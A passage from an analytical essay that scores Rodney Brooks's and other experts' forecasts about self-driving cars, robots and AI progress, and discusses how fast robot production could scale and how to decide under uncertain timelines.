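A "no earlier than" prediction is correct if the event happens after that date or never happens. A forecaster who knew nothing about robots could have written "no earlier than 2040" beside every item and have a nearly perfect record today. Predictions with a latest date are a harder test, and Brooks has done worse on those. He expected a major city to ban human drivers from a large area by 2031, and now says that date is in "grave danger". He also expected space companies to be taking tourists on short flights more than once a week by 2026, which they are not. Both predictions were too optimistic, which supports his general caution but shows that his dates were not very precise.

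Brooks also grades his own predictions. In January 2026 he wrote that nobody had demonstrated anything at all that could deliver a parcel over the last ten yards, but in 2025 the start-up RIVR had tested a robot on wheeled legs that carried parcels to doorsteps in Austin. His prediction required the parcel to be put inside the front door, which the robot did not do, but it did part of the task. The State of AI Report, an annual review that also grades itself, made 69 predictions between 2018 and 2025 and counts 33 as correct, 13 as partly correct and 23 as wrong. Most of those had to come true within a year, so its misses are easier to see.

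The most important dispute is over remote help. Waymo's cars have no driver, but they can send requests for guidance to staff at a control centre. In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco turned off the traffic lights at many junctions. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, often sending requests for staff to confirm that it was safe. The staff could not keep up, and waiting cars blocked the streets. Waymo also pays people about $20, through an app, to do small jobs such as closing a door that a passenger left open.

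Brooks does not count services with remote help as self-driving, so he says that companies have not delivered the cars they promised. Since January 2025 he has given such cases a separate mark, "hemming and hawing". But he applies the rule unevenly. In July 2026 he agreed to count services with remote help towards his 50-city prediction, where doing so does not change the result. He has not done so for the taxi service he expected no earlier than 2032, where it would make him wrong by eight years. His other objection to counting Waymo as that service is that it often drops him some distance from his house.

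Whether remote help should count depends on the question. A taxi driver needs to know how many people the service employs. If one remote worker can look after 20 cars, most of the driving jobs could still disappear. For someone asking how intelligent the car is, the unusual situations it can't handle are the most informative. In *Five new technology predictions for the next decade*, Brooks suggested measuring how often a person has to intervene, which serves both purposes. He expects this rate, which companies rarely publish, to determine whether such services make money.

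### Other sceptics

Brooks's predictions are mostly about machines in the physical world. Other well-known sceptics have made predictions about language models, with less success.

**Yann LeCun** said on Lex Fridman's podcast in January 2022 that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, because no text explains this. Language models could answer questions about such situations within about a year. In January 2025 he predicted that within five years nobody sensible would use language models as the central part of an AI system. That prediction runs until 2030, but the leading systems of late 2026 are still built around language models.

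**Gary Marcus**, a cognitive scientist, published the essay "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" in March 2022. GPT-4 came out a year later, and progress has continued since. Two months after the essay, he offered Elon Musk a bet that no AI would be able to do more than two of five things in 2029: explain a film, explain a novel, cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, write 10,000 lines of faultless code from a description, and turn ordinary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. AI systems can now convert the proofs, and they seem close to handling the film, the novel and the code. Only the cooking looks unlikely to be achieved by 2029. Marcus has done better with short-term forecasts, and correctly predicted that general AI would not arrive in 2025.

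Richard Sutton is a sceptic about language models but not about neural networks. In "The Bitter Lesson" (2019), he argued that general methods that use more computing power eventually beat methods that rely on researchers' own knowledge. Brooks replied a week later in "A Better Lesson" (2019) that people still supply much of the design. For example, convolution works because its inventors knew that an object is the same object wherever it appears in a picture. Sutton's lesson has held up well since, and Vedder argues in "The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda" that it now applies to robots. In September 2025, Sutton said on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast that language models only imitate people and would be overtaken by systems that learn from experience. He gave no date, so nobody can score the forecast yet.

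**Andrej Karpathy**, a co-founder of OpenAI, said on the same podcast in October 2025 that general AI was about ten years away. He noted that people had quietly dropped physical work from its definition. He had found AI coding agents of little help on an unusual project, but by January 2026 he reported that agents were writing about 80% of his code, up from about 20% in November. His forecast for general AI may still prove right, but his view of coding agents was out of date within a few months.

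### Forecasters who expected too little

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts by the public, AI researchers, company leaders, himself, and "superforecasters" (people with an unusually good record of predicting world events). Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. Experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected in six months usually took six to 18 months.

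| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task, in human working time, that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
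| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

Todd's forecasts for both tests were more optimistic than most but still far too low. The largest error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem was about 2054. A proof made with AI settled one, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was one of the few people who had predicted such progress, but when he did so in July 2025, Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

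The size of these errors depends on how far ahead people were forecasting. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast for the end of 2025 was quite accurate. Forecasters expected a score of 40% on FrontierMath and the result was 40.7%, but they were 20 points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skill. Todd also notes that most forecasters, including him, correctly expected no large effect on economic growth or employment by now.

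Todd's results are strong evidence against caution about what software can do. None of his questions involved a robot, so the results are little help in predicting when a machine will wash an elderly person.

The same gap appears in the boldest current forecasts of general AI. On 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They define this as the point at which an AI company would rather have AI and no human researchers than the world's best human researchers and no AI. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. They sometimes describe that system as better than top experts at "virtually all tasks", but their more specific definition leaves out building, nursing and cooking,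 so it matches the narrower sense of general AI.

Lifland and colleagues rely mainly on an estimate by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR estimates that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as in the past, though it would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times, and that perhaps 80% of the acceleration comes from AI itself. Lifland and colleagues convert this into a 1.7-times speed-up from AI alone. Three months earlier, even under their most aggressive model, the chance of such a large effect by November was less than 4%.

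A surprise of that size is a good reason to change a forecast, but also a reason to distrust the model behind it. The group had already moved its dates in April, when *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) brought Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that could replace a company's programmers forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. Others, including the writer Naam (2026) in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, doubt that AI's help with research will compound at all. Even so, the group's earlier forecasts have done well. Todd reports that events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as in its 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, which many readers thought absurdly fast.

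### How quickly software spreads

ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in 2023, a year after its release, and more than 800 million by October 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* reported 1.2 billion weekly users across all the company's products. The figures are not strictly comparable, but they imply that the number of users doubled about every ten months. This growth, in less than four years, is hard to reconcile with Brooks's rule that software takes 20 years or more to spread.

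Brooks says that software spreads faster if the machines to run it already exist, and ChatGPT's users already had phones and computers. They could also start without anyone's permission. A hospital or bank that wants to use AI for important decisions must change its procedures, check the results and decide who is responsible for mistakes. Brooks's rule may still hold for that kind of adoption. The 5.7% of work tasks in Todd's table suggests that such adoption was still far from complete at the end of 2025, even though hundreds of millions of people were using chatbots.

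### Why caution worked better for robots

In January 2025 Wladawsky-Berger quoted Brooks as saying that we were not on the verge of eliminating coding as a job, replacing human workers with humanoids, replacing drivers worldwide, or replacing scientists with AI. Nearly two years later, the claims about humanoids and drivers have held up easily. Programmers and scientists still have jobs, but AI does far more of their work than it did then.

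One reason for the difference is that mistakes in code are easier to fix. A programmer can run an AI's code, see that it fails and ask for another version, so an AI that writes code can be useful even if it is right only 80% of the time. Most physical jobs need much higher reliability.

Training is also slower for robots, which have to act in real time or in imperfect simulations. Developers can give every user an improved language model by the next morning, but a better hand has to be manufactured and fitted to each robot. In August 2026, The Information's *Robots Are in Their GPT-2 Era* reported that robots still struggled to untangle cables and chop vegetables.

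Brooks also knows more about robots than about language models. He considered predicting a collapse in the price of Bitcoin in 2018 but decided against it because he had no expertise. He now advises himself to predict only in fields he understands, and his record supports that advice.

Robots may now be catching up. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) describes an index that compares robot policies on shared tests. In November, two general language models that control robots by writing code, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, took first and second place, ahead of every model designed for robots. For two years, the leading policy's odds of outscoring π0 had doubled about every five months. Since September they have doubled about every five weeks, and they are now roughly 100 to 1. The language models' robot scores rose much more than expected from their coding ability,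 so Playground thinks developers have begun training them specifically for robots.

However, a model that outscores one from 2024 may still be unable to do a job. On the hardest tasks in one test with real robots, the best language model finished one in ten, and each success took about 30 minutes and cost about $115 in computing. Playground calculates that within a year the best model would finish nine in ten of these tasks if progress continued at the pace since September, or about a quarter of them at the slower two-year pace.

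Brooks warned about such calculations in his 2017 essay. The storage on Apple's best iPod roughly doubled every year from 2002 until it reached 160 gigabytes in 2007. Ten more doublings would have given about 160,000 gigabytes in 2017, but the best iPhone that year had 256. Storage stopped doubling partly because few customers needed more. Robots that fail nine times in ten have plenty of room to improve, so their progress may continue, but the iPod example shows why we cannot predict for how long from three months of data.

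### Could AI researchers speed up robotics?

If AI can soon do the work of the best AI researchers, the long history of slow progress in robotics may be a poor guide, because AI could design better robot policies, simulators and hands. Davidson and MacAskill go further in *When will AI transform the physical world?* and discuss physical industry that eventually doubles every week, with natural resources as a limit. Their first stage would not need robots, because AI would direct human workers. Later, automated factories would build more automated factories.

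Cheap robots would give companies a strong reason to try replacing workers. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* describes a hypothetical $30,000 robot that works around the clock and replaces a person who costs $30 an hour. It would save $30 × 24 × 7 = $5,040 a week and pay for itself in about six weeks. The calculation assumes that the robot does everything the person did, at the same speed and without repairs. UBTECH's figures for its current robots gave a payback time of years.

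The first limit is the time experiments take. Suppose a project needs five months of design and programming and five months of physical trials. If AI makes the design and programming ten times faster, the project takes 5.5 months instead of ten, so it runs about 1.8 times as fast. Even if design and programming took no time, the project would only run twice as fast unless the trials got faster too.

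Engineers can speed up some trials by running many robots at once. To be 95% confident that a robot fails less than once in 1,000 attempts, they need about 3,000 attempts without a failure. At three minutes each, these would take one robot 150 hours, but 100 robots could finish in an hour and a half. Testing whether a finger joint lasts 10,000 hours in normal use, however, takes almost 14 months, no matter how many joints are tested at once. Engineers can increase the load to make parts fail sooner, but then they must show that the harsher test predicts ordinary wear. Better simulation would help with both kinds of trial, so much of the dispute is about how accurate AI could make it.

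Factories and parts come next. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, asked what would happen if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work. A new factory takes at least six to nine months to build in China and usually two years or more in the West, though converting a car factory can be quicker. Most parts are plentiful. The scarcest are precision reducers, the gears that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into a slow, strong one. The world makes about 3 million of one important type a year, and a typical humanoid needs six, so

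3,000,000 ÷ 6 = 500,000 humanoids a year,

if no other industry used any. That is about 30 times the number of humanoids built in 2025. More dexterous hands could triple the number of reducers each robot needs, so better hands might mean fewer robots.

If demand surged at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think factories could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. Building one for each of a billion workers would take a century at a steady 10 million a year, but less than seven years if output doubled annually from that level.

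These estimates assume that people run the factories and robots do not yet help build other robots. Someone who expects superhuman AI in 2027 will think them too low. But they also assume robots that can already do most manual work, and no such robots exist yet. A delay of two or three years between capable software and millions of capable robots therefore seems likely even on optimistic assumptions. ChatGPT's users had a much shorter wait, but the delay is still far less than the fifty years Brooks allows for reshaping an economy.

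### The cost of being wrong

People who expect too much may waste money, choose the wrong career or neglect more useful work. Brooks's strongest example of this is elder care. In 2018 he assumed that governments and companies would foresee the shortage of carers and pay for basic research on robots that could safely lift and steady a person. He says they did not, and he now expects such robots to arrive much later than 2028. Meanwhile, investors have spent billions on humanoids that cannot safely touch a frail person.

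People who expect too little of AI may have no time to prepare. In the EconTalk interview *Rodney Brooks on Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Brooks argued that slow progress would let people adapt. If progress is fast, workers have less time to retrain and governments have less time to write laws. Lifland and colleagues fear a worse outcome, because they think companies do not yet know how to make a superhuman AI researcher behave as intended. They want the industry to pause or slow down before anyone builds one.

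A person can act without first deciding which error is more likely, because different decisions need different levels of confidence. Suppose someone puts the chance of a sudden advance at 30%. If an emergency plan costs 1 and being caught without one would cost 20, they should make the plan, because the expected loss without it is 0.3 × 20 = 6. But they should not build a robot factory that costs 1 and brings in 1.5 only if the advance comes, because the expected return is 0.3 × 1.5 = 0.45.

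Rachman and colleagues imagine a care home in 2036 where robots carry meals and laundry, make beds and fetch water, giving staff more time with residents. A government could sensibly fund trials and write safety rules for those robots now. It would take a much larger risk by training fewer carers on the assumption that robots will also be able to lift people out of bed.
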